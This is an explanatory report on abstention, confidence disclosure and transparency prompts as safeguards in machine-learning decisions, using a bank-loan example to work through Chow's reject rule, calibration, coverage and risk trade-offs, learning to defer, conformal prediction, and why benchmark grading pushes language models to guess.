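# Abstention, confidence disclosure and explanation as safeguards on machine-learning decisions

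## The three safeguards and what counts as using them

Abstention, confidence disclosure and transparency prompts are safeguards on machine-learning systems that help make decisions about people. A machine-learning system is software that derives its own rule from past examples instead of following one written by a programmer. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) lists job applications, mortgages, insurance claims, welfare and bail among the areas where organisations use such systems. All of these systems make mistakes, and the person affected may not know that software was involved.

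Abstention means that the system leaves a case undecided. The case then goes to a person or another test, or stays undecided. Confidence disclosure means showing a person the system's confidence as a number, a category or a phrase. A transparency prompt is a notice or explanation telling a person that an organisation used a model, how the model works or why it made its decision. Lending is a useful example of how these safeguards fit together because a bank can apply all three to a single loan.

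### One loan, from application to outcome

Suppose a woman applies for a small unsecured loan on a bank's website. She is the *affected person*, the one the decision is about. The bank is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions. A loan officer who works with the system's output is an *operator*. With a different system, the operator might be a doctor or a content moderator.

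(Lawyers use some of these words differently. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the online text of part of the EU's AI Act, a deployer is much the same thing, but "operator" covers the companies that make, import, distribute or deploy a system. The same article mentions "affected persons" without defining them.)

The bank first converts her answers and credit record into points. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examination manual whose text dates from 2007, describes the usual method. An analyst takes a sample of old cases, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 rejected applications. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have repaid, so the analyst has to make assumptions about them. The analyst then looks for facts that separate good accounts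 from bad ones, such as past payments, current debt and time with the present employer. Each possible answer earns points, which add up to a score.

Suppose she scores 610. Most credit scores only rank people by risk, so this number is not itself a probability. The bank converts it to one with an odds chart, a table showing how many earlier borrowers with each score repaid. If 80% of those with about 610 points repaid, the bank estimates an 80% probability that she will repay. This is an estimate of a *posterior probability*, the probability of an outcome given the facts of the case. Before reading the form, the bank knew only the repayment rate for applicants in general.

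A *classifier* is a program that assigns each case to a category, here "safe" or "risky". Scantamburlo and colleagues explain that many classifiers first compute a score and then compare it with a *threshold*, the cut-off at which the answer changes. Where to set the threshold is a business choice. If the bank earns $100 on a loan that is repaid and loses $300 on one that is not, it breaks even when the probability of repayment, p, satisfies 100p = 300(1 − p), so p = 75%. At 80%, our applicant is worth lending to, with an expected gain of $20. A higher threshold would let in fewer people who would not repay, but it would also turn away more who would have.

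*Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management*, a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another US bank regulator, lists four possible results of automated processing: automatic approval, automatic refusal, a recommendation to approve and a recommendation to refuse. Recommendations generally go to a member of staff. Most decisions on unsecured loans like hers are automatic, so no operator sees them.

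### Calibration

Every later use of a confidence score depends on its *calibration*, which is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the predictions are correct. Of 100 cases that a well-calibrated model scores at 80%, about 80 turn out as predicted. If only 65 do, the model is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

This error is expensive for the bank. If it lends to 100 such applicants, it expects to gain $100 on each of the 80 who repay and lose $300 on each of the 20 who don't, for a profit of $2,000. If only 65 repay, it gains $6,500 and loses $10,500, for a net loss of $4,000.

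The model may still rank applicants well. Applicants scored at 90% may well repay more often than those scored at 80%, so checking only the order of the scores will not reveal the problem. Calibration also does not carry over from one lender to the next. The FDIC warns that the same credit-bureau score represents different odds at different banks because their borrowers differ, and that models lose predictive power as the economy and the population change.

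### Where each safeguard enters

Abstention happens after the model scores a case and before the outcome is decided. The bank sets two cut-offs instead of one. It automatically approves applicants at 80% and above, automatically refuses those below 60%, and sends everyone in between to an underwriter, an employee who assesses loans. The FDIC calls this middle range a cut-off band and notes that some banks have one. When the case passes to a named alternative, such as the underwriter, the abstention is also a *deferral*. Engineers call a classifier's ability to abstain its *reject option*, which can be confusing in lending because the term refers to withholding an answer rather than refusing an applicant.

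A miscalibrated score undermines this. Our applicant, scored at 80%, gets her loan automatically, without anyone looking at her file. If the correct figure was 65%, she belonged in the band, and a person should have reviewed her application.

A band also catches only some kinds of doubt. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where good and bad cases look alike, from novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the training examples. An applicant with a very unusual history might score 95% because the training examples included no one like her, and a band in the middle of the scale would miss her case.

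Confidence disclosure appears beside the score. The loan officer's screen might show "80% likely to repay", "medium risk" or just "approve". It might also show how much evidence supports the 80%, since the same figure could rest on thousands of similar borrowers or on a dozen. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues note in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* that people struggle to interpret estimates of uncertainty.

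The two safeguards can interfere with each other. A system that sends the underwriter a file marked "recommended approve" has left the decision to a person but still shown its answer. Bhatt and Sargeant (2024), in *When Should Algorithms Resign?*, expect that showing people uncertain predictions would make their decisions worse, and suggest that organisations block the output when uncertainty passes a chosen level. Their paper is a short proposal without an experiment of its own, but it raises a choice the bank has to make, whether to pass on the case with or without the machine's opinion.

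A transparency prompt can go to the loan officer or the applicant. The officer might see which facts lowered the score. The applicant might read on the form that software will assess her, or get a letter afterwards with the reasons for a refusal. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, point out that front-desk staff often just communicate decisions, while more senior employees set the logic behind them. An officer can therefore have a good explanation of a result but no power to change it.

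Neither "transparency prompt" nor "transparency" has a settled definition. (Here, "prompt" does not mean the text people type into chatbots.) Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, counts eight types of transparency, according to who receives the information and who benefits from it. For example, transparency can help a developer find a bug, help an applicant challenge a refusal, or help a shop persuade a customer to buy by explaining its recommendation. Tomsett and colleagues use "transparency" for information about a system's inner workings and training data, and "explanation" for the reasons behind a particular output. The system builders who took part in *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) meant different things by transparency for developers, for users and for governance, which included records such as those of data consent and licences. Bhatt, Antorán and their co-authors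 count uncertainty as a form of transparency, which would make confidence disclosure a kind of transparency prompt.

This report uses "explanation" in a sense closer to the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, which calls for telling people when they are dealing with an AI system and, where feasible and useful, giving them plain information about the factors or logic behind a decision. Confidence disclosure is a separate safeguard because a bank can show how sure a model is without explaining why.

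### Where the ideas come from

Each safeguard has its own history. In 1970, C. K. Chow derived a rule for when a pattern-recognition classifier should withhold its answer. In 1975, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan described the certainty factors that MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections, used to express how far evidence raised or lowered belief in a hypothesis. In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present a model in terms a human understands, and proposed ways to test it. The same year, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, did not contain the right to explanation that people now associate with it.

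Not all of these works demand that machines behave in a certain way, and none of them obliges a bank to abstain, disclose or explain. Chow solved a problem in pattern recognition, and Shortliffe and Buchanan built a medical program. Wachter and her co-authors argued that a law did not contain a right to explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim did prescribe something, but mostly to other researchers.

### When a feature becomes a governance mechanism

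A cut-off in a settings file is a technical feature, but it becomes a governance mechanism when someone is required to set it, someone can check it, and someone is accountable for it.

A bank can easily overlook where the abstention band is set. If it keeps the setting a vendor's engineer left, nobody at the bank has decided which applicants get a human review. The OCC wants the appropriate level of management to approve the criteria for automatic approvals and manual reviews, with a clear audit trail of the approval process. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) similarly treats the threshold as the deployer's policy, which outsiders should be able to inspect.

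Under the FDIC's guidance, someone independent of the model's designers validates it by testing whether it ranks people correctly and works as intended. Government examiners sample the bank's validation work rather than validating the model themselves, so a clean examination is evidence about the bank's checking and only indirectly about the model. Sometimes a vendor will not share the model's formulas and gives the bank a third party's validation report instead, but the bank's management remains responsible.

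It also matters to whom someone is responsible for a safeguard. *SoK* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes machine-learning governance as a relation between an owner who claims to have managed certain risks, users who must decide whether to trust the claim, and a regulator who audits it. The FDIC's chapter focuses mostly on the risk that borrowers will not repay the bank. Banks must also comply with consumer lending laws, but a band that someone has carefully set, checked and answered for with repayment risk in mind mainly protects the bank. It may do little for an applicant whom the model wrongly scores at 55%.

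The conflict of interest is greater with explanations. A lender may fear that applicants who understand the model will game it, a concern that Tomsett and colleagues take seriously. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, reply that organisations making the decisions also use arguments about gaming and trade secrets to hide self-serving behaviour. They would make the duty to disclose depend on how accurate the model's proxies are and on the pattern of its errors. Leaving disclosure to the deployer alone seems hard to defend.

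### Five stages of implementation

When an organisation reports that it "has" one of these safeguards, it could mean any of five things.

| Stage | In the loan example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Required | A rule obliges the bank to send doubtful cases to a person | The legal text, and the date from which it applies |
| Built | The lending software allows two cut-offs | Product documentation or a demonstration |
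| Switched on | The bank has set the cut-offs apart, and cases do reach underwriters | Settings and logs |
| Received | The underwriter sees that the model was unsure, or the applicant sees her notice | Observation, interviews, delivery records |
| Effective | Decisions are better, or easier to contest, than they would otherwise be | A comparison with and without the safeguard |

Even the first stage is hard to define. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an amending regulation moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. That regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the National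 Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers credit assessment. At the end of 2026, these duties are therefore law, but no bank has to meet them yet.

Even when a rule applies, that doesn't prove anyone has built what it requires. Banks can also build things without a rule, and the FDIC presents the cut-off band as something some of them choose. Software that allows a band may be running without one. If the bank sets both cut-offs at 75%, the band has no width and every case is automatic. The OCC observes that many bank managers prefer, because of cost, to route as many applications as possible through the automated options, so they have a standing incentive to keep the band narrow.

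A safeguard can be turned on without reaching the person it is for. For example, an underwriter may receive a file with no sign that the model was unsure about it, or an applicant's notice may be in terms and conditions that she never opens.

A person can also receive an explanation without being helped by it. Tomsett and colleagues distinguish an explanation, the information a system provides, from an interpretation, the understanding a person gains from it. Weller recounts a 1978 experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a library photocopier. They succeeded in 60% of attempts when they gave no reason, 94% when they gave a real one (being in a rush) and 93% when they gave an empty one (having to make copies). A small favour between strangers is very different from a refused loan, but the result makes plausible Weller's worry that a deployer could soothe people with empty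 explanations.

When a model abstains and sends doubtful files to an underwriter, decisions improve only if the underwriter judges those files better than the model would have. Some files are doubtful because they lack the facts needed to decide them, and the underwriter may do no better on these.

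## Chow's rule for when a classifier should abstain

C. K. Chow first worked on abstention at the Burroughs Corporation in the 1950s, where he studied a cheque-reading machine that recognised digits printed in magnetic ink. A read head turned each digit into an electrical signal, but worn printing and equipment noise distorted the signal, so it sometimes matched two digits about equally well. In his 1957 paper, Chow gave the machine the option of rejecting a character instead of naming it. In 1970, by then at IBM, he published a second paper on how many errors a given amount of rejection prevents. Agrawala reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

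Chow pointed out that misreading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than misreading it as a nine, presumably because an asterisk would not be mistaken for an amount of money. His 1957 design therefore assigns a loss to every combination of true character and decision, counting rejection as one of the decisions. For each signal, the machine calculates the expected loss of every possible decision and selects the one with the lowest.

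### Deriving the rule from three costs

The familiar version of the rule needs only three costs. Suppose every correct answer costs c, every abstention costs a and every wrong answer costs w, with c the smallest and w the largest. For a given case, let m be the highest posterior probability, that of the likeliest class. If the classifier answers, it should name that class, and it will be right with probability m. The expected cost of answering is then

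mc + (1 − m)w.

Abstaining costs a, whatever the true class turns out to be. It is the cheaper choice when a < mc + (1 − m)w. Subtracting c from both sides gives a − c < (1 − m)(w − c), and dividing by w − c gives

1 − m > t, where t = (a − c) / (w − c).

The classifier should abstain when its chance of getting the case wrong, 1 − m, is greater than t. The threshold t is the extra cost of abstaining divided by the extra cost of an error, both measured relative to a correct answer. If correct answers cost nothing and abstaining costs a fifth as much as an error, the classifier should abstain whenever its chance of error is more than a fifth.

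If the penalty for abstaining is high enough relative to the penalty for an error, the rule never abstains. With K classes, the posterior probabilities add up to 1, so the highest is at least 1/K. When t is greater than 1 − 1/K, the threshold of 1 − t is lower than 1/K, so the highest posterior always exceeds it. This happens above t = 0.5 for two classes and above t = 0.9 for ten digits. When two classes are equally likely, a guess is wrong half the time, so abstaining is worse than guessing if its penalty is more than half the penalty for an error.

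### Four loan applicants

Suppose a wrong decision costs a bank 10, a review by an underwriter costs 2 and a correct decision costs 0. Then t = 0.2, and the bank should automate a decision only when the more likely outcome, repayment or default, has a probability of at least 0.80.

| Probability of the likelier outcome | Expected cost of an automatic decision | Cost of a review | Cheaper choice |
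|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 2 | Automatic |
| 0.83 | 1.7 | 2 | Automatic |
| 0.72 | 2.8 | 2 | Review |
| 0.55 | 4.5 | 2 | Review |

Deciding all four automatically has an expected cost of 9.5. Sending the last two to an underwriter reduces it to 0.5 + 1.7 + 2 + 2 = 6.2. Coverage, the share of cases the system decides itself, falls to 50%. Selective risk, the error rate among those cases, falls from about 24% to 11%. The bank also pays for some unnecessary reviews, since the system would have been right 72% of the time about the third applicant and 55% about the fourth.

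This calculation treats a bad loan and a mistaken refusal as equally costly, but for the bank in the earlier example, a bad loan cost $300 and a mistaken refusal only $100. Chow's 1957 method handles unequal costs by comparing the expected cost of each decision, including review. If p is the probability of repayment, approval has an expected cost of 300(1 − p) dollars and refusal 100p dollars. If a review costs $60, approval is cheaper than review when p is above 80%, and refusal is cheaper than review when p is below 60%. The bank used these cut-offs, so its band makes sense if it values a review at $60. If a review cost more than $75, there would be no band, because the cheaper of approval and refusal never has an expected cost above $75, which it reaches at p = 75%.

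Sousa and Cardoso (2018), in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option*, use credit scoring as an example and let the costs of an error and a review differ between good and bad customers. They add that people typically use the same error cost and the same review cost for both classes, which brings back the simple rule with one threshold.

### How many errors a rejection prevents

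Chow's 1970 paper relates E, the share of all cases that the classifier gets wrong, to R, the share that it rejects. If the bank lowers t from 0.20 to 0.19, the newly rejected cases are those with a chance of error between 19% and 20%. The classifier would have got about 20 of every 100 such cases wrong. Raising R by a small amount ΔR therefore lowers E by about t × ΔR, or, in calculus notation, dE/dR = −t.

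As t falls, each additional rejection prevents fewer errors. At t = 0.05, another 100 reviews prevent only about five. Chow remarked that, in practice, removing the last few errors generally required an excessive number of rejections.

The same relation gives the total error rate. At t = 0, the classifier answers only when it is certain and makes no errors. As t rises, it accepts more cases, and each newly accepted slice adds errors equal to its size times the current value of t. Adding up the slices gives

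E(t) = −∫ s dR(s), with s running from 0 to t.

The minus sign appears because R falls as the threshold rises. In the loan example, each applicant is a quarter of the total, so the two automatic decisions contribute 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.17 = 0.055. The bank should expect to decide 5.5% of all applicants wrongly, or 11% of those it decides automatically. No accepted case has a chance of error above t, so the selective risk cannot exceed t.

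This sum uses only the model's probabilities, so Chow could estimate an error rate from unlabelled cases, whose right answers nobody has looked up. He valued this because finding a reading error usually took a human inspector, while the machine could count its own rejections. A bank has even more reason to want such an estimate, since it may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays.

Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell examined this estimate in a 1972 paper, also in Agrawala's volume. They found that when the model's probabilities are correct, the estimate is more precise than counting errors on the same number of labelled cases. An error count scores each case as 0 or 1, while the model's probability distinguishes a case that was nearly a coin toss from one that was almost certain. With two classes and a true error rate of 20%, their formula gives a variance per case of at most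 0.06, compared with 0.16 for an error count.

The advantage depends on having the right probabilities. Fukunaga and Kessell also ran simulations in which they estimated the model's parameters from samples, as anyone building a real system must, and the method then "drastically underestimates" the errors. The same faulty probabilities determine which cases the classifier accepts and how many errors it is expected to make on them. If the earlier model that was overconfident by 15 percentage points scores 100 applicants at 80%, Chow's formula gives 20 errors, but 35 occur, and collecting more unlabelled data would not reveal the other 15.

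Chow suggested another, less risky use for the relation, as a check on the model's assumptions. An engineer can calculate from those assumptions how errors and rejections should trade off, then compare the result with what happens in operation. If a bank expected to send 10% of applicants to review and is sending 25%, its model probably no longer fits the people applying. A review rate that matches the expected one is weaker evidence that the model still fits, because the link between score and repayment can change while the spread of scores stays the same.

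### One threshold or several

Chow proved that his rule is optimal when the true posterior probabilities are known. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) object in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that real classifiers only estimate these probabilities, so a single threshold may not be optimal.

Suppose a model overstates every applicant's probability of repayment by 10 points, and the bank automates a decision when the model gives either repayment or default a probability of at least 80%. One applicant has a true repayment probability of 75%, so an underwriter should review her file, but the model gives her 85% and the bank approves her automatically. A second applicant has a true default probability of 85%, high enough for automatic refusal, but the model estimates 75% and an underwriter reviews the file unnecessarily. Raising the threshold to 90% would send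 the first applicant's file to review, but also more files like the second. Lowering it to 70% would avoid the second review but automatically approve more people like the first.

The remedy is to give each predicted class its own threshold. Here the bank could require 90% for "will repay" and 70% for "will default", which would put both applicants where they belong. (A class in this sense is an outcome such as repayment, and has nothing to do with social groups.)

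Fumera and colleagues report a proof that, for any rejection rate, some set of class thresholds is at least as accurate on the accepted cases as Chow's single threshold. The guarantee is modest, because setting all the class thresholds equal reproduces Chow's rule. It is difficult to find better thresholds from limited data. Their algorithm starts with thresholds so low that the classifier rejects nothing, then raises them in small steps, each time choosing the change that adds the most accuracy per extra rejection. It stops when it can't improve accuracy further without exceeding a chosen limit on rejections. This search may not find the best combination of thresholds.

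They tested separate thresholds for each class on 10,944 pixels from remote-sensing images of farmland near Feltwell in England, which the classifier had to label as sugar beet, stubble, bare soil, potatoes or carrots. In comparisons at rejection rates of up to 20%, the class thresholds beat Chow's rule with both a nearest-neighbour classifier and a neural network. But they set the thresholds using the same test pixels on which they measured accuracy. Five thresholds will usually fit a given set of pixels better than one, so part of the gain may not carry over to new images. The argument against a single threshold is sound without the experiment, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

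A bank that knows how its probabilities are wrong can also correct them directly. If it subtracts 10 points from every estimate of repayment in the example, a single threshold works again.

### Reviewers, queues and unfamiliar cases

Chow's formula assigns a fixed penalty to abstaining, regardless of what happens to the case afterwards. This is reasonable for reading cheques, since a person can usually make out a smudged digit, but less so for lending, since an underwriter can't tell from a file whether the applicant will repay.

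Suppose the underwriter gets 20% of doubtful files wrong. Each review then costs 4, made up of 2 for her time and an expected 0.2 × 10 = 2 for her mistakes. If the bank still reviews the same two applicants, its total expected cost is 0.5 + 1.7 + 4 + 4 = 10.2, compared with 9.5 without any reviews. Using the true cost of 4 in the formula raises t to 0.4, so the bank should review only the applicant at 0.55. This brings the total to 9.0, which is only 0.5 less than with no reviews, so most of the apparent saving came from assuming a perfect reviewer.

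The burden of a review is also unlikely to stay fixed. An underwriter with three files can easily take another, but if she has 300, an extra file will delay everybody behind it. When staff time is the limit, it may be easier to decide how many cases staff can handle and give them the most doubtful ones. Chow's 1957 paper also covers this approach. For a given rejection rate, rejecting the cases with the lowest values of m leaves the fewest errors.

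An abstention band in the middle of the scale can also miss an applicant unlike anyone in the training examples, because Chow's rule assumes that every case belongs to a known class and that the model describes each class accurately. A posterior probability only compares the classes with each other. Suppose that, according to the model, one in a million good borrowers and one in 100 million bad ones have the applicant's history. If good and bad borrowers are equally common, her probability of repayment is 99%, even though her history is very rare in both groups.

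Catching such cases requires a different test. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter that compares each case with the training examples and removes unusual ones before the classifier makes a prediction. In *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention*, Managoli, Sahasranand and Prabhakaran (2025) study a related problem in which an adversary may have tampered with some of the data. Their detector measures how far the data are from what would be expected under each of two hypotheses. It chooses a hypothesis if the data are close enough to it and abstains if they are far from both.

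Chow's classifier abstains when sound data are ambiguous. Managoli and colleagues use abstention for nearly the opposite purpose and count abstaining on sound data as an error. Their results concern long runs of samples from a single source, so they don't directly provide a test for one loan application. But they do show that doubt about which known class fits and doubt about whether the data can be trusted require separate checks, and a bank may need both.

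### Who sets the costs

Applying Chow's rule is arithmetic once someone has supplied the costs and the probabilities. A bank can test the probabilities against outcomes, but the costs are partly value judgements. Chow's 1957 paper describes them as losses to the system, in dollars or some other unit of utility, and takes them as given in advance without discussing who should set them.

With cheques, this leaves out relatively little, because the organisation running the machine pays for inspections and for much of the trouble that errors cause. But if the bank wrongly refuses a loan applicant, it misses at most $100 of profit, while she may lose a car she needs for work. Sousa and Cardoso describe developers weighting the two kinds of error to suit a measure of business performance, such as profit or market share, but they don't list the applicant's loss among these measures.

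Including the applicant's loss can change who gets a review. In the bank example, a review costs $60 and a mistaken refusal costs the bank $100. If a mistaken refusal also costs the applicant $200, automatic refusal is cheaper than review only when 300p is less than 60, where p is the probability of repayment. The threshold for automatic refusal therefore falls from 60% to 20%, and an applicant scored at 55%, whom the bank would have refused automatically, now goes to an underwriter.

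Counting applicants' interests can also move the other cut-off. A loan that someone cannot repay may harm her as well as the bank. If that harm is valued at another $300, the bank should approve automatically only above 90%. Reviews also burden applicants with delay and paperwork, and including that burden would narrow the band. Taking applicants into account can therefore lead to more human review or less, and the bank cannot decide where the cut-offs should be from its own accounts alone.

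Some of these costs, such as an hour of staff time and a family's lost home, are hard to compare because they have no common unit. A deployer can avoid naming a cost for abstention by setting a ceiling on selective risk and automating as many cases as possible, or by setting a minimum coverage and minimising selective risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) prove in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, with a threshold on the expected cost of answering.

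A coverage target therefore implies a judgment about how bad a wrong decision is compared with a review, even if nobody states it. In the four-applicant example, automating exactly half the cases gives the same decisions as any review cost between 1.7 and 2.8. A manager who approves 50% coverage has in effect decided that one wrong decision is as bad as roughly four to six reviews. It would be better to write that figure down so that an auditor or an applicant's lawyer could dispute it.

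Many applicants may share the score at the threshold. Sending all of them to review may then miss the coverage target, while sending none may leave more errors than necessary. The optimal rule that Franc and colleagues derive picks some of them for review at random, so two people with identical files can get different treatment. This is efficient, but a bank might still prefer to pay the extra cost of reviewing everyone at that score.

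Adding up expected costs is itself a moral choice, because the total is the same whether errors are spread evenly or fall mostly on one group of applicants. Abstention by trained models can also affect groups unequally. US bank regulators want management to approve a cut-off, but that approval means little unless management also knows which costs determined the cut-off and whose losses were left out.

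## Abstention in trained models, and whom it disadvantages

Chow's rule requires the true probability of each outcome, which nobody knows for a loan applicant. In practice, engineers use an estimate from a model trained on past cases as a *confidence score*. A neural network gives each possible answer a raw score, then converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, the largest of which serves as the confidence score. Engineers can instead train several models and treat disagreement among them as doubt, or run one network repeatedly with random parts switched off and see how much its answer varies.

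These scores are often badly calibrated, but abstention can still work. Hendrickx and colleagues note that it is often enough for the scores to rank cases correctly. If a model gives 99% to cases that should get 90%, and 90% to cases that should get 75%, the second group is still the one to send to review. However, the engineer can't take the scores literally when choosing a cut-off.

Instead, she runs the model on labelled cases that it didn't see in training. If the bank wants to automate 80% of its decisions, she sets the threshold at the confidence level that 20% of these cases fall below. She needs fresh cases because a model may fit its training examples too closely, making its confidence on them a poor guide to its confidence on new ones (Ruggieri and Pugnana, *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, 2025).

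### Ambiguity, novelty and three designs

Ambiguity, where good and bad cases look alike, has two causes. The recorded facts may not determine the outcome, as when two borrowers have identical files and only one later loses her job. Or the model may be too simple, as when it draws a straight boundary between good and bad borrowers but the real one is curved. Training on more examples of the same kind fixes neither problem.

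More examples often help with novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. The training set may have left out some kinds of people, or the population may have changed since. Ruggieri and Pugnana mention a medical system that withholds predictions for patients younger than those in its training data. Detecting novelty takes a separate check, such as counting the training examples close to the new case.

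Hendrickx and colleagues divide abstaining systems into three designs. A *separated* design puts a novelty filter in front of the classifier. The filter works with any classifier and makes it easy to tell why a case was stopped, but it has no information about where the classifier makes mistakes. In a *dependent* design, the classifier answers first and a second step checks its confidence. This suits ambiguous cases and is easy to add to an existing model, but it is only as good as the confidence score. In an *integrated* design, abstaining is one of the answers the model learns to give.

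*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* describes an integrated model that answers YES, NO or TBD ("to be decided"). It chose the right label in 82.6% of 44,597 test cases. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.80 for TBD, compared with 0.83 for YES and 0.85 for NO, so TBD was the hardest of the three answers to learn. This design needs training examples labelled TBD. Whoever labels them decides what counts as too little evidence, and that judgement is harder for an auditor to inspect than a threshold.

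### Coverage and selective risk

Lowering selective risk, the error rate on the cases a model decides, usually requires lower coverage. Suppose a bank tests its model on 1,000 past borrowers and sorts them by the model's confidence. The table shows what happens as the bank lowers the confidence threshold so that the model decides more cases.

| Cases the model decides | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk |
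|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 most confident | 20% | 4 | 2.0% |
| The 400 most confident | 40% | 14 | 3.5% |
| The 600 most confident | 60% | 34 | 5.7% |
| The 800 most confident | 80% | 70 | 8.8% |
| All 1,000 | 100% | 130 | 13.0% |

A plot of the last column against coverage is called a *risk-coverage curve*. If the confidence scores were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be flat at about 13%, because abstaining would remove right and wrong answers in equal proportion. A manager who can accept 9% errors can automate 80% of cases. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 2% error rate for this model, but that rate applies to only about a fifth of the applicants.

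### A guaranteed error rate

The 3.5% in the table comes from only 400 cases, so the bank may have been lucky. In 2010, Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener studied how much coverage a classifier can keep while meeting a limit on its risk. In the simplest setting, one of the rules being considered is always correct. If the classifier answers only when all the rules that fit the training examples agree, it never makes a mistake, though it may abstain often.

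In 2017, Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv published an abstention method for neural networks that have already been trained. The engineer sets a limit on selective risk and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, and the method searches for the threshold with the highest coverage that satisfies both.

Suppose the bank wants a risk of at most 5% and will accept a 5% chance of being wrong about that. At 40% coverage, the model made 14 errors in 400 cases. If the true risk were 5%, a sample this size would contain 14 errors or fewer about one time in ten, so the bank can't rule out that risk. At 20% coverage, 4 errors or fewer in 200 would happen less than 3% of the time, so this threshold passes if it is the only one the bank tried. If the bank tried all five thresholds and kept the best, it needs stronger evidence for each, and 4 errors in 200 is no longer enough. Testing more borrowers could provide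 that evidence.

The guarantee holds only while new applicants resemble those in the test. It also covers only the average error rate across everyone the model decides on, so a small group can have a much higher error rate without violating it.

### Learning to defer

Selective risk doesn't measure what happens to the cases the model passes to a human. In 2018, David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed *learning to defer*, in which the system learns where the human makes mistakes as well as where the model does. It is trained to minimise the model's losses on the cases it keeps plus the human's losses on the rest, which can include a penalty for the time the human spends.

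Learning to defer can reverse the order in which a confidence threshold would send cases to review. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right about one applicant and the underwriter has a 65% chance, because the file lacks information unavailable to both. For a second applicant, the model has an 85% chance and the underwriter 97%, because she can phone the employer. A confidence threshold would send her the first file before the second, while a system that has learned to defer would keep the first and send her the second.

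Training such a system is difficult because each decision counts as either 0 or 1 errors, while training algorithms improve a model in small steps and need a measure that changes gradually. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag solved this by treating "defer" as an extra class and replacing the error count with a smooth function. They proved that minimising this function leads to the best deferral rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Training the classifier and the deferral rule together also allows the classifier to be fitted mainly to the cases it will keep.

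Learning to defer requires a record of what the human decided on the same cases, and Ruggieri and Pugnana say this usually exists for only a small sample. In lending, the underwriter's mistaken refusals also mostly go undetected, because refused applicants have no loan to repay. In experiments with simulated decision-makers, Madras and his co-authors found that deferral could make the overall process fairer even when the human was biased, because the system learned not to defer cases that the human handled badly. Learning this requires the correct answers, which a bank has for only some applicants.

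### Sets of answers

*Conformal prediction* lets a model return several possible answers when it is too uncertain to give just one. A machine reading cheques might return "4 or 9", which gives an inspector more information than a blank.

In the common version, the engineer takes 99 labelled cases from outside the training set and records the total probability the model gave to the wrong answers in each case. She sorts these 99 numbers from lowest to highest and, for a 90% guarantee, takes the 90th. If that number is 0.70, the set for each new case includes every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.30. If new cases come from the same population as the 99, at least 90% of the sets will contain the right answer on average, even if the model is badly calibrated.

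An applicant with an 80% probability of repayment gets the set {repay}. One with a 60% probability gets {repay, default}, which is certain to be correct but gives the bank no information. When there are only two outcomes, predicting both amounts to abstaining. The method is more useful when there are many possible answers, as in diagnosis.

The 90% guarantee is again an average. If a group making up 80% of applicants gets correct sets 95% of the time, the other 20% could get them only 70% of the time and the guarantee would still hold. An engineer can set a separate cut-off for each group, but she then needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, and has fewer cases to set each cut-off from.

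### Why language models guess

A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most of them award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for abstaining. A model with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. Developers choose between models by these scores, so they favour the ones that guess.

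The paper also explains where some false answers come from. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, the paper's theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that a model can still avoid such errors by abstaining.

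The standard remedy is to subtract L points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right is then worth p − L(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). This is Chow's rule with points in place of dollars. The model should answer when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty is 1, or more than 75% sure if the penalty is 3.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how grading affects the case for a safeguard in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. They asked four models the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test.

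| Model | Accuracy, without and with the safeguard | Score when errors cost one point, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 |

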